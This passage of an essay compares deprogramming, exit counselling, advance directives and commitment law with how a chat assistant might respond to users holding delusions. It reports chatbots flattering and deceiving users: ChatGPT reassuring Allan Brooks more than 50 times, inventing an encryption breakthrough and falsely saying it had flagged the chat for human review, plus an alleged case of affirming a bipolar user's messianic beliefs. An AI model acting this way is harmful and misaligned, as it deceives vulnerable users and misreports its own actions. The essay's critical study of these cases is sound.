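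Dependence matters most in the companion case. The woman has hidden the relationship from her family, so the assistant may be the only one she confides in. It can stop saying that it loves her, since that only withdraws a false statement. But if it told her it wouldn't keep talking to her until she admitted that it has no feelings, it would be using her loneliness to pressure her, much as the deprogrammers used confinement.

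Such pressure would also lead people to fake agreement, as Scott did with Ross. The man in the neighbour case could type "you're right, they're innocent" to get his rent application finished and then write the warning letter himself. The assistant would learn nothing about his actual beliefs from that reply, and it couldn't see his face, as Ross could see Scott's. The man would also have learned to hide what he believes.

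The comparison with deprogramming overstates what is wrong with an assistant that disagrees once and then keeps helping. Peterson's father could have told her what he thought of The Way, and both dissenting judges in her case could have accepted that. Justice Wahl said that parents may use speech and persuasion to change an adult child's mind. But an assistant could also be used to pressure people more easily and on a larger scale than deprogrammers could. A deprogrammer needed a van, accomplices and a willing client for every target, and he risked prison. A company could build similar pressure into an assistant with one change to its training and apply it to every user who seemed deluded.

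The assistant sometimes resembles the recruiters more than the deprogrammers. Leal said that "large doses of attention and listening and care" kept her at the camp, and a companion chatbot supplies the same things. If the assistant told the woman in the companion case that it was conscious and loved her, it acted as a recruiter. *Molko* suggests that whoever made the false statements should answer for them, which requires no force against her. The assistant should correct its own claims plainly, without waiting for her to ask. It should then let her decide what she thinks, following Shapiro.

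The correction may come too late to change much. Molko and Leal argued that the church could not undo weeks of influence by finally giving its name, and the court thought this plausible enough for a jury to hear. An assistant that says what it is on the first evening leaves a user much freer than one that admits it after two months of declarations of love.

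## Consent: exit counselling and wishes that conflict

### From abduction to invitation

In the mid-1970s deprogrammers seized Steven Hassan, a young member of the Unification Church. He reacted so badly that his father promised he could leave if he first listened and talked to the deprogrammers. Hassan gave up the church, but years later he realised that he still resented the people who had taken him. He went on to become a well-known exit counsellor. *Ethical Problems in Exit Counseling* (Alnor and Enroth, 1992) quotes his view that a captive's fear "is not conducive to good counseling".

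Other deprogrammers had similar doubts. In 1980 a newsletter for former Unification Church members printed a letter, prompted by a conversation with Hassan, that asked readers which methods were ethical. By the mid-1980s a few practitioners refused to take part if anyone held the member by force. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (2002), by the sociologist Stephen Kent and the exit counsellor Joseph Szimhart, gives further reasons for the change. Some members had by then spent decades in their groups, so a quick intervention was unlikely to work, and some counsellors had earned degrees in psychology or social work and had careers to lose.

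Langone and Martin (1993) wrote *Deprogramming, Exit Counseling, and Ethics* to distinguish exit counselling from deprogramming, because some people who still used force called themselves exit counsellors. They defined exit counselling as a "voluntary, intensive, time-limited, contractual educational process". It typically cost $2,000 to $4,000 for three to five days, while deprogramming cost $10,000 or more, mainly because it needed a security team. They also thought that force undermined the deprogrammers' message, since a convert has little reason to trust someone who criticises his group's ethics while holding him captive. They didn't endorse deprogramming but thought it might be defensible for children, or for an adult whose life was in imminent danger when nothing milder would work.

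### What happens in an intervention

The family makes the first contact, and much of the work happens before the member arrives. In an account on the International Cultic Studies Association's website, Carol Giambalvo describes using an interview and a questionnaire to learn what worries the relatives. This screens out families with the wrong motive, such as objecting to a son's fiancée because of her race. The relatives then spend two or three days, sometimes more, learning what the group teaches and how to talk to the member, while the counsellors watch how they behave under pressure and decide who should take part.

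When the counsellor meets the member, he presents the member's involvement in the group as a family problem and asks him to help review information about it. Over three or four days, they may go through books, videos, press reports and the group's internal documents. A former member often joins them, partly to answer questions about the leader and partly to show that people can leave without coming to harm. The member is often defensive at first and later asks questions and voices doubts. The member can end the discussion at any time. If he decides to leave the group, he may spend a few weeks at a rehabilitation centre. If he decides to stay, the team is supposed to accept his decision.

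Practitioners disagree about how much they should offer beyond information. Hassan relies less on documents and more on building rapport, improving the family's relationships and exploring the member's fears and sense of identity. This may work with people whom facts don't persuade, but it comes close to giving therapy to someone who hasn't asked for it.

Giambalvo says the purpose of exit counselling is to enable a fully informed choice, and that getting the member out of the group is only a desired outcome. This claim is hard to accept entirely, because families who pay thousands of dollars are usually hoping the member will leave. But a counsellor who believes it has less reason to keep pushing once the member has heard the information and decided to stay.

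### The rules practitioners wrote for themselves

A group of exit counsellors who preferred the title "thought reform consultants" published a code of conduct, written by Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants*. Its most important rule concerns who the client is. The family is the client while it seeks advice, but the member becomes the primary client when the intervention begins. Several other rules protect whoever is the client at the time:

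- The consultant explains the purposes, goals, procedures and limits of the work before it starts or as it starts.
- The consultant stops immediately if anyone restrains the client or prevents him from leaving, unless the law has authorised it.
- The consultant doesn't use hypnosis or similar techniques without the client's fully informed consent.
- The consultant encourages the client to direct his own life, and neither makes decisions for him nor makes him dependent.

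The code has a gap when the client changes from the family to the member. Consultants and clients must agree on the problem and the goals before an intervention begins, but until then the only client is the family, so the member becomes the client after other people have decided what is wrong with him. An assistant could avoid this by treating the user as its client from the start, whoever pays for the account, and by asking what he thinks the problem is. The man in the neighbour case might answer that he can't sleep, and the assistant could help with that even if they disagreed about poison.

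Nobody had to sign the code, and no independent body enforced it. Alnor and Enroth had objected to earlier plans for self-regulation because the exit counsellors on the monitoring committees had an interest in protecting their colleagues and their fees.

### Counselling that takes no side

Dick Anthony, the psychologist who criticised the brainwashing theory, proposed in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* (1980) that members should instead be able to choose "nonideological" counselling about the new religions and their own reasons for joining. A centre in Berkeley was then organising such a programme.

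Anthony thought many converts to the strictest groups were looking for moral certainty in a society that seemed to have lost it. Deprogrammers told converts they had been passive victims, so the converts never learned what had attracted them and might join a similar group later. Ordinary psychotherapists did little better, because converts saw them as opponents of religion and stayed away. Converts might choose to see a counsellor who attacked neither the group nor religion, and feeling secure in that relationship might help them examine their motives.

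The proposal is less neutral than its name suggests. Anthony expected successful clients to soften their "closed" attitudes and to hold their beliefs more symbolically and less literally. The woman in the prophet case believes literally that God speaks to her, so by this standard she would still need to make progress even if she were happy and well. Still, asking what a belief does for someone is a useful alternative to arguing about whether it is true. An assistant could ask her what she hopes the fast will bring, if it is willing to accept an answer that leaves her faith unchanged.

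### How voluntary it is

A member who is free to leave a meeting has not necessarily agreed to attend it. Kent and Szimhart distinguish three ways of starting an intervention. In an overt meeting, the member knows who the counsellor is and agrees to talk. In a surprise meeting, the family tells the member about the counsellor shortly before he arrives. In a covert meeting, the counsellor might "casually" meet the member at a party, strike up a relationship and steer the conversation towards the group.

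Alnor and Enroth describe a surprise meeting that went wrong, based on the sworn statement of a woman who belonged to a ministry called The Bible Speaks. Visiting her family in December 1984, she found a stranger there with a hallway full of boxes. He falsely said he knew her father through church. When she realised why he had come and got up to leave, her father and brother held her back, and she eventually escaped through the basement garage. Alnor and Enroth hadn't spoken to either side. But after a broader inquiry they concluded that only a few of about fifteen major American exit counsellors seemed to act with integrity, and that fees above $20,000 were not unusual. They were evangelical Christians who also faulted some counsellors for not teaching correct doctrine, so they had their own view of what members should come to believe.

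Exit counselling can be hard to refuse even when the person is free to leave. A daughter who comes home for Christmas and finds an exit counsellor in the living room can go straight back to her group. But she would also be walking out on her parents, perhaps while they are in tears, and might fear that they won't invite her again.

Practitioners reply that the member controls the meeting however it began, and that families confront relatives about alcohol in a similar way. Some groups also warn their members against counsellors, so a meeting announced in advance might never happen. In 1983 the leader of The Way, the group Susan Peterson belonged to, called the voluntary approach a "new mental terrorism". As a safeguard, Giambalvo requires families to accept that she will leave if anyone physically prevents the member from leaving.

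These replies give some support to a surprise meeting in which the counsellor immediately says who he is. They don't justify a covert one, because a member can't refuse an intervention that he thinks is a chat at a party. The counsellor is hiding his purpose, as David Molko's recruiters did. The consultants' own rule about explaining the purpose at the start appears to forbid this.

An assistant begins with more consent than most exit counsellors, since the user opened the conversation. But the man in the neighbour case opened it to get a letter written, so the assistant should tell him before it raises doubts about the poisoning. In the companion case, the woman may listen only because she fears losing the assistant if she refuses. It can tell her that she is free to drop the subject and keep talking to it about something else.

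### Weak evidence on outcomes

Kent and Szimhart found no systematic research on which interventions work, partly because counsellors kept their methods secret so that groups couldn't prepare members for them. The best-known figures are about deprogramming. Michael Langone surveyed 94 parents in the early 1980s and found a success rate of 63%. The parents were not a random sample, they judged the results themselves, and success meant that their child had left the group. A separate survey of more than 400 former members found that those who had gone through deprogramming recovered in an average of 14 months, compared with 24 months for the others. But it left out everyone who returned to a group and stayed.

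An editor's preface to the consultants' code says that by the mid-1980s many people considered exit counselling at least as effective as deprogramming, but it gives no figures for exit counselling. Research by Eileen Barker and Saul Levine suggests that many members would have left without help, so without a comparison group, even a high success rate would be little evidence that the counselling worked. The case for preferring exit counselling to force therefore rests on its respect for the member's freedom and its lower risks, and would hold even if force worked slightly better.

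### What "against their wishes" can mean

"Please don't argue with me about this" can express several wishes. The man in the neighbour case may mean that he doesn't want to read anything against his belief. If so, he is like a member who sees the exit counsellor and goes home. Unless someone is in danger, the assistant should stop giving him reasons. It can still decline to write the warning, and it should answer honestly if he later asks what it thinks.

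The user may dislike disagreement but still be willing to hear it. If he complains about arguing but keeps asking questions such as "Then why does the water taste of metal?", he is asking for an explanation, and the assistant can give one without overriding his wishes. When the assistant can't tell whether he wants it to stop disagreeing, it can ask, "Should I leave this alone, or tell you if I notice something that doesn't fit?"

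A person's wishes can also conflict over time. Suppose the amateur in the proof case asked the assistant in March to look for every possible gap, and in May tells it to stop. Normally the latest instruction counts, because people are entitled to change their minds. An expert may have checked the proof since March. But the amateur may have been sleeping three hours a night, and may have made the March request for exactly this situation.

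The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land in several years and intends to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age, he does ask. Some people think she should keep her promise to the young man, while others think the older man may decide about his own property. Since he is sane at both ages, the example shows that neither the earlier wish nor the later one automatically takes priority.

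The hardest wish to establish is the one a person would have on reflection. Someone who cares about the woman in the companion case may say that she would want to know the truth about the assistant if she could think calmly. That may well be right, but deprogrammers said much the same about their captives. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants can use the claim to bully the actual person. An assistant should give weight to a reflective wish only if the user has left some evidence of it, such as a remark last winter that she was afraid of losing touch with reality.

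### Instructions from an earlier self

People with mental illnesses can leave such evidence deliberately. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well states which treatments they would accept or refuse in a later crisis, or names a person to decide for them. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, also asks others to override the objections the writer expects to make when ill. It is named after Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged for release.

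Many patients want a directive, but few have one. In 2006, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published a survey of about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities. Between 4% and 13% had completed a directive, depending on the city, while roughly 70% wanted one if somebody would help them. In a related trial with 469 patients, 61% of those offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive or named a decision-maker, compared with 3% of the others. None of the patients who completed a directive used it to refuse all treatment.

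Evidence that directives prevent compulsory treatment is mixed. An English trial of crisis plans that patients wrote with their clinicians, published in 2013 with 569 participants, found no significant reduction in compulsory admissions. In a French trial with 394 participants, published in 2022, people who had experienced mental illness themselves helped one group of patients write directives. In that group, 27% had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. Neither trial tested whether a directive makes someone more willing to question a delusion.

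When Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in Britain, 82% of 565 respondents endorsed self-binding, mostly because they knew that illness distorted their thinking. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may overstate support.

The main objection is that the later self may be right. A woman who once wrote "if I become very religious, I'm ill" may have converted without being ill. The man in the neighbour case could have written a note about his tendency to suspect people and then moved next door to someone who really was poisoning him. Whoever decides that the writer is now ill can also be wrong. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser warned in the 1980s that such contracts might let psychiatrists confine people who didn't meet the usual legal standard.

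Supporters can answer that people who have been ill before often know how an episode begins. "I stop sleeping and start giving away money" is a much better trigger than "I become religious". But this doesn't help people in their first episode, who made up most of the patients in the Vanderbilt study of chatbot-linked psychosis.

### Asking an assistant for a challenge in advance

*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), which reviews about 15 reported cases of AI-associated delusions, proposes "digital advance statements" that would build a patient's plan for preventing relapse into an assistant's behaviour. For example, a user could write, "If I tell you I've barely slept and have a special mission, show me this note, say plainly if you disagree, and suggest that I ring my sister." A stricter plan would restrict the patient's access to chatbots during acute psychosis.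 The 2026 case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends exploring this option with patients.

Such a note permits much less than a Ulysses contract with a hospital. It lets the assistant say a few sentences that the user can ignore, whereas a hospital might lock him in or inject him with medication. The assistant can be less certain that he is ill before it acts on the note, because a mistake would mostly just annoy him.

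If he can delete the note at once while he is ill, it may disappear just when he needs it, but if he can never delete it, the assistant will keep interrupting him with it for as long as he keeps the account. One compromise is a delay before deletion takes effect, perhaps three days, which he chooses when he writes the note. During the delay, the assistant shows him the note once and then respects his request for quiet. The note can remind him of what he once thought, but it can't bind him to it, because he could still open another chatbot.

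A man might also write a note at the height of a manic episode: "I finally see clearly. If I ever doubt my mission, tell me it's real." The assistant can't reliably tell when he was well, but it can treat this note differently from one that requests an honest opinion, because this one asks it to affirm something whether or not it is true.

Telling an assistant about an illness may not be enough to make it protect the user. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who says he told ChatGPT about his bipolar diagnosis and medication. The suit alleges that during a manic episode in 2025, the chatbot used this information to deepen his engagement, encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and didn't direct him to professional help when he asked for it. He attempted suicide, and paramedics revived him. No court has ruled on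 these claims. If they are true, the chatbot had the information an advance statement would contain, but nothing ensured that it would use that information to protect him.

### Allan Brooks and fifty requests for a reality check

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times article, follows the conversation through its transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks spent 300 hours on it over 21 days and wrote 90,000 words, while ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

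ChatGPT praised Brooks's loose remarks about mathematics as revolutionary. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, was sceptical. At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and each time it reassured him.

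When he wanted proof, ChatGPT claimed to have used their theory to crack the encryption that protects payments and private messages. It urged him to warn the authorities, and he contacted the American National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT said this was because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. He skipped meals, slept less and used more cannabis. His friends were a poor check on his beliefs because several got caught up in the story too.

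The silence from experts eventually made him doubt again. He asked ChatGPT whether the work had all been a hallucination, and it insisted that the work was sound. He then described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange that the discoveries were not real.

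Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist, who met him after the episode, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks's case resembles the proof case in its subject, but his wishes were the opposite. He kept inviting disagreement, so ChatGPT could have told him the truth without paternalism.

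Brooks's requests for a reality check failed because he made them to ChatGPT, whose claims he doubted, like a convert asking his recruiter whether the group is sound. Gemini helped him because it received the whole story in a single message and had no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. It was not simply a better judge, since when the reporters gave parts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. When a user asks for a reality check, an assistant could imitate Brooks's use of Gemini by passing the user's claims to a copy of itself with no memory of the conversation and showing the user the answer.

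The truth hurt Brooks even though he had asked for it. In an interview published by the American radio station WAER (2026), he called the experience the most traumatic of his life and said he had had suicidal thoughts. He also tried to get ChatGPT to report what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later analysed the transcripts, recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that the chatbot told Brooks it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. An advance instruction could fail in the same way if a user asked an assistant to alert his sister when he seemed unwell, and it promised to do so but had no way to contact her.

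## Incapacity and danger: the law of involuntary commitment

An advance statement helps only people who wrote one before they became ill. When someone refuses help and has left no instructions, most countries let doctors or courts detain them for psychiatric reasons under certain conditions. American states do this under two powers, one to care for people who can't look after themselves and one to protect the public. Ferleger, in *The Evolution of Disability Rights Litigation (and some stories)*, observes that the law has traditionally required less when the state claims to be helping someone than when it claims they are dangerous. Either claim can lead to the same confinement, and since the 1970s judges have demanded more evidence for both.

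### Why illness alone is not enough

In 1956 Kenneth Donaldson visited his elderly parents in Florida and said a neighbour in Philadelphia might be poisoning his food. His father thought he had delusions and asked a court to commit him. A judge found he had paranoid schizophrenia, and a state hospital held him for nearly 15 years, mostly without treatment. Donaldson had earned his own living for about 14 years and had never endangered anyone. A halfway house offered to take him, and a college friend asked four times to look after him, but the superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused every offer. Donaldson got out soon after O'Connor retired and immediately found a responsible job in hotel administration.

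In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a state may not simply confine a harmless person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. Neither an accurate diagnosis nor the public's discomfort changes this. If discomfort were enough, the state could also lock up the "socially eccentric". The judges didn't need to know whether anyone had poisoned Donaldson's food, because he was entitled to his freedom either way.

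The court did not decide whether a state may detain a harmless person for treatment, because the hospital had barely treated Donaldson. Chief Justice Burger, who agreed with the result, pointed out that Donaldson had refused treatment and that therapy rarely works on someone who denies being ill. Such denial could be a reason to worry more about a person, but Burger's point also suggests that arguing with him against his wishes will achieve little.

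The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar position in a Dutch case, for which the Council of Europe's *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* gives the background. In 1968 Frits Winterwerp stole documents from a registry office, and the police later found him lying naked in a cell. The authorities sent him to a psychiatric hospital, and local courts renewed his detention year after year, although he insisted that he was neither ill nor dangerous. In 1979 the European judges set three conditions for detaining someone as a person "of unsound mind":

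- Objective medical evidence reliably shows a true mental disorder.
- The disorder is of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement.
- The disorder persists for as long as the confinement does.

Emergencies are an exception to the first condition. The judges added that a state may not detain someone merely because his views or behaviour depart from his society's norms. Winterwerp's detention met the conditions. The European Court of Human Rights (1981) later recalled that he won on other grounds, including the right to have a court review his detention. The court still applied the same three conditions in *Denis and Irvine v. Belgium* (2021).

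### Danger and grave disability

Most American states require a mental disorder and at least one of three further findings. The wording differs from state to state.

| Test | What the state must show besides a disorder | What would normally fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to others | He is likely to hurt someone seriously | An alarming belief, with no sign that he will act on it |
| Danger to self | He is likely to attempt suicide or injure himself badly | A choice that most people would find too risky |
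| Grave disability | He can't meet basic needs such as food and shelter | A strange or poor way of living that he can manage |

The parents in *Katz* could not meet the test of grave disability. This test is close to a broad reading of danger to self because, as the judges noted in *O'Connor*, a person who cannot avoid ordinary hazards is in danger even if he does not intend to hurt himself. Danger without mental illness is also not enough for psychiatric detention. Ferleger cites *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital for being potentially dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill.

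A delusion can be evidence under any of these tests. A man who thinks his food is poisoned may stop eating, and one who thinks his neighbours will kill him tonight may attack them first. But the court needs evidence that the belief is leading to such behaviour. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), federal judges in Wisconsin required a recent act, attempt or threat of substantial harm. Such a rule protects people whose beliefs merely sound frightening, but it may force a family to wait until serious harm has nearly occurred.

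Someone who meets a legal test for commitment may still not need a locked ward. Ferleger describes a 60-year-old woman with dementia whom the authorities in Washington, D.C., committed after she wandered the streets with her possessions in a shopping bag. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), a federal court ruled that the authorities had to explore less restrictive arrangements before confining her indefinitely.

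### Clear and convincing evidence

In December 1975 the police arrested Frank Addington in Texas for threatening his mother, who then asked a court to commit him. He had already been in state mental hospitals many times. Witnesses described serious delusions, repeated threats against his parents, assaults in hospital and heavy damage to property. Addington accepted this testimony and admitted that he was ill, but he disputed the claim that he was probably dangerous. A jury decided against him after a six-day trial.

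In his appeal, *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court had to decide how strong the evidence must be. In an ordinary lawsuit about money, the side with slightly better evidence wins, so both sides bear about the same risk of a mistake. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts nearly all the risk on the state. The Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the two.

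The justices rejected the lower standard because a wrongly committed person loses his liberty and acquires a stigma, while the state gains nothing by confining someone who doesn't need it. They also worried that a jury might commit someone because of a few odd incidents, even though everyone acts strangely at times. A demanding standard reminds jurors that they need to find "something more serious than is demonstrated by idiosyncratic behavior".

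The judges gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Commitment is not a punishment. Leaving a seriously ill person untreated also harms him, so it isn't clearly better to free ten ill people than to commit one healthy person. Psychiatric diagnosis depends so much on interpretation that a state might never be able to meet the criminal standard. And a mistaken commitment can be discovered later, because doctors keep observing the patient, and his family and friends keep asking about him.

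Critics dispute this balance. The law article *Clear but Unconvincing* argues for the criminal standard in indefinite commitments and would leave the problem of unreliable psychiatric opinion to experts and legislators. Donaldson's case also weakens the court's last reason, since the hospital repeatedly refused his friend's requests about him. An assistant has even less reason to expect that someone will correct its mistakes. In the companion case, the woman has told nobody about the relationship, so no relative will notice if the assistant misjudges her.

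### Detained patients who can refuse treatment

Whether someone may be detained is a separate question from whether doctors may treat him without his consent. British Columbia's law treated the second as settled by the first. It presumed that every involuntary patient consented to whatever psychiatric treatment the hospital's director authorised, even if the patient could decide for himself. Mach (2026), in *BC Supreme Court*, reports that Justice Lauren Blake struck down this "deemed consent" in July 2026 and gave the legislature six months to replace it. She found that it reinforced a stereotype that people with mental disorders can't make decisions. According to *Court finds B.C.'s involuntary mental health treatment scheme unconstitutional* (The Canadian Press, 2026), she accepted that the law had a serious purpose but noted that every other province and territory pursued it less drastically.

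The claimants had not challenged detention itself. The province's schizophrenia society, the BCSS, stresses in *New reforms must retain involuntary admission and treatment* that the ruling leaves detention in place.

Two older cases show that someone can be seriously deluded and still make his own decision. In the English case *Re C* (1994), a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia developed gangrene in his foot while at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15%. C refused the operation. He believed he had had an international career in medicine and had never lost a patient, and he was confident that he would survive with God's help and good care. Less drastic treatment helped, but the hospital refused to promise that it would not amputate in the future.

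The judge asked whether C could take in and retain the information about his treatment, believe it, and weigh it to make a choice. He decided that C could, and he prohibited any amputation without C's written consent. C's delusions about medicine did not disqualify him from making a medical decision. The hospital could still treat his schizophrenia without his consent, because English law provided for that separately.

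*Starson v. Swayze* (2003) concerned the refusal of psychiatric drugs. Scott Starson, who had no formal training in physics but had published with a Stanford physicist, was in hospital after making death threats. He refused medication because earlier drugs had dulled his mind and he valued his work above everything else. An Ontario board found him incapable of making that decision, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, six to three. The majority held that a patient need not accept his doctors' diagnosis if he can recognise that he may have the symptoms they describe and can foresee the consequences of his choice. It thought the board had asked what was best for Starson instead of whether he could decide. The dissenting judges thought the board had enough evidence that he couldn't see what refusing would do to him.

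Without treatment, Starson remained ill and in hospital. By 2005 he was eating and drinking so little that his life was in danger, and the board again found him incapable. This time doctors medicated him, and he improved. The majority may still have been right about his capacity in 1999, but he lost years of freedom because his refusal was respected.

### The English test of capacity

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, turned ideas like those in *Re C* into a general test. A person lacks decision-making capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes him unable to do any one of these four things:

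1. understand the relevant information
2. retain it for long enough to decide
3. use or weigh it in deciding
4. communicate the decision

The Act presumes that adults have capacity, so anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show that this is more likely than not. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so. They may not treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". The test applies at a particular time, so a person may be unable to decide about surgery on Monday but able to on Thursday.

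Most of the difficulty in assessing people with delusions concerns the third ability, using or weighing information. A man may repeat everything a doctor says about a drug yet be unable to use any of it, because he is certain that the doctor works for his enemies. To an assessor, he can look much like someone who has weighed the information and rejected it. The unwise-decision rule is meant to stop assessors from inferring incapacity from a decision they dislike. They have to examine how he reached it, for example by asking what would change his mind or whether he can imagine the advice being true of someone else.

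Many psychiatric patients have the capacity to decide about their own treatment. In a study published in 2008, Gareth Owen and colleagues interviewed 200 people admitted to psychiatric hospitals in London and judged that 60% lacked this capacity. The other 40% had it, so an assistant can't infer from a diagnosis or a hospital stay that a user lacks capacity.

Agreeing requires capacity as much as refusing does. Ferleger describes Darrell Burch, who was found bruised, bloody and hallucinating beside a Florida highway. Burch signed papers for voluntary admission while he believed he was entering heaven, then spent five months in hospital without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that he should have had a hearing. Similarly, a confused user who types "yes, go on, convince me" may not have given an assistant much permission.

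### The disability convention's challenge

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and Article 14 provides that a disability "shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". The committee that monitors the convention reads these articles as a ban on all involuntary psychiatric detention and treatment, including detention based on both a disorder and danger. It wants states to help people make decisions instead of making decisions for them.

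The committee has a good argument about discrimination. Many people without a mental disorder are dangerous, such as a violent husband or a habitual drunk driver, and the police must usually wait until they commit an offence. A person with schizophrenia who poses the same risk can lose his freedom before he commits one. Kevin Love, a lawyer at the British Columbia legal aid society CLAS, relies on the same convention when he objects to deemed consent.

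Opponents reply that support can't help someone who currently believes every helper is an impostor. In 2015 Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that the committee's reading could deprive ill people of other rights, including the rights to health and to life. Australia and Norway ratified the convention with declarations that it permits compulsory treatment as a last resort. The United States has signed but never ratified it.

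The psychiatrist George Szmukler and the lawyer John Dawson proposed, as a compromise, a single law for physical and mental illness that permits treatment without consent only when a person lacks capacity. Criminal law would deal with dangerous people who have capacity, whether or not they are ill. Northern Ireland passed a single law of this kind in 2016 but has brought only parts of it into force.

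An assistant can avoid much of the discrimination by applying the same rules to everyone. If it refuses to write threats for any user, it can decline the man's letter without deciding whether he is deluded. The committee's objection would apply more strongly to a rule that the assistant argue only with users it suspects are ill.

### Pressure for lower thresholds

Many families have the opposite complaint, that the law intervenes too late. In 1973 the American psychiatrist Darold Treffert described patients as "dying with their rights on", because the law prevented anyone from treating them until they were dangerous. A mother may watch her son stop washing, lose his job and move into a car, and be told at each stage that he isn't ill enough. The *Psychiatric News* article "Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning" (2026) reports that nearly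 a third of people treated for a first episode of psychosis or mania enter treatment involuntarily.

California responded to such complaints with Senate Bill 43, signed in 2023. Grave disability had meant being unable to provide for one's own food, clothing or shelter. According to the ABA Journal's *California aims to expand mental health treatment with new conservatorship definition*, the bill extended it to people who can't provide for their personal safety or necessary medical care, and to people with severe substance use disorders. Every county has had to apply the new definition since January 2026.

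Families hoped the law would get their relatives into treatment, and disability advocates feared a wave of forced medication. Neither has happened so far. *This law was supposed to force more Californians into mental health treatment* (Kendall and Wiener, 2026) found that the number of conservatorships had barely changed in most of the largest counties. *California Mental Health Reform* (Song, 2026) puts the initial rise in long-term conservatorships at 4%. A wider definition probably has little effect where there are too few beds and staff.

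On 24 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, that encourages civil commitment for mentally ill people who endanger themselves or others, or who live on the streets and can't care for themselves. It directs the attorney general to seek the reversal of court precedents that impede this policy and offers states help in adopting "maximally flexible" standards. The order can't change state commitment laws, and *O'Connor* still binds the states.

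States have since moved in different directions. In Kentucky, advocates and lawmakers celebrated a law that they say gives courts more tools (Buczek, 2026, *New Kentucky law expands mental health treatment options*). North Carolina officials want fewer unnecessary commitments and more voluntary care (Knopf, 2026, *‘The story is always the same’*).

England and Wales are raising their threshold for detention. The current law, from 1983, allows detention in the interests of a patient's health or safety or to protect others. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, doctors will need to find that "serious harm may be caused" to the patient or someone else, and that the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm justify detention. Because the test explicitly includes likelihood, a terrible but remote possibility will not justify detention on its own. The new test is not yet in force, and Camden Council,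 a London local authority, tells its staff to expect no substantial changes before 2027.

### Predicting violence and measuring benefit

Any test based on danger depends on someone's ability to predict it. In 1993 Charles Lidz and colleagues published a study of patients at a psychiatric emergency department in Pittsburgh. They compared 357 patients whom clinicians expected to be violent with 357 similar patients who had raised no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group were violent, compared with 36% of the second. The clinicians did better than chance overall, but they missed a lot of violence, and their predictions for women were no better than chance.

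Structured questionnaires mainly help identify people who are safe. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues combined data from 73 samples, totaling 24,827 people, many of them offenders. Among people whom the violence tools rated as risky, 41% were later violent, while 91% of those rated low-risk were not. The 41% figure would be far lower in a population where violence is much rarer, such as an assistant's users.

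Delusions add less to predictions of violence than people tend to assume. Paul Appelbaum and colleagues followed more than 1,000 discharged American patients and reported in 2000 that those with delusions were not more violent than the others. A 2013 London study by Jeremy Coid and colleagues linked some delusions, including persecutory ones, to violence when the belief made the person angry. Anger and plans are therefore better warning signs than the strangeness of a belief.

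The benefit of compulsion is also uncertain. An English trial of compulsory treatment outside hospital, led by Tom Burns, randomly assigned 336 patients with psychosis to either a community treatment order, which can last for months or years, or a much shorter period of supervised leave. Within a year, 36% of each group were back in hospital. The trial didn't compare compulsion with complete freedom, and it excluded patients whom doctors thought too risky to randomise.

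Researchers can't ethically detain people at random, but doctors differ in how readily they commit patients. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues (2025) used these differences in the county around Pittsburgh to study people whom some doctors would have committed and others would have released. Commitment nearly doubled these people's risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and their risk of being charged with a violent crime. The result doesn't apply to people whom almost every doctor would detain, who may benefit a great deal. It suggests that compulsion can do the most damage in borderline cases, perhaps because people lose jobs and homes while in hospital.

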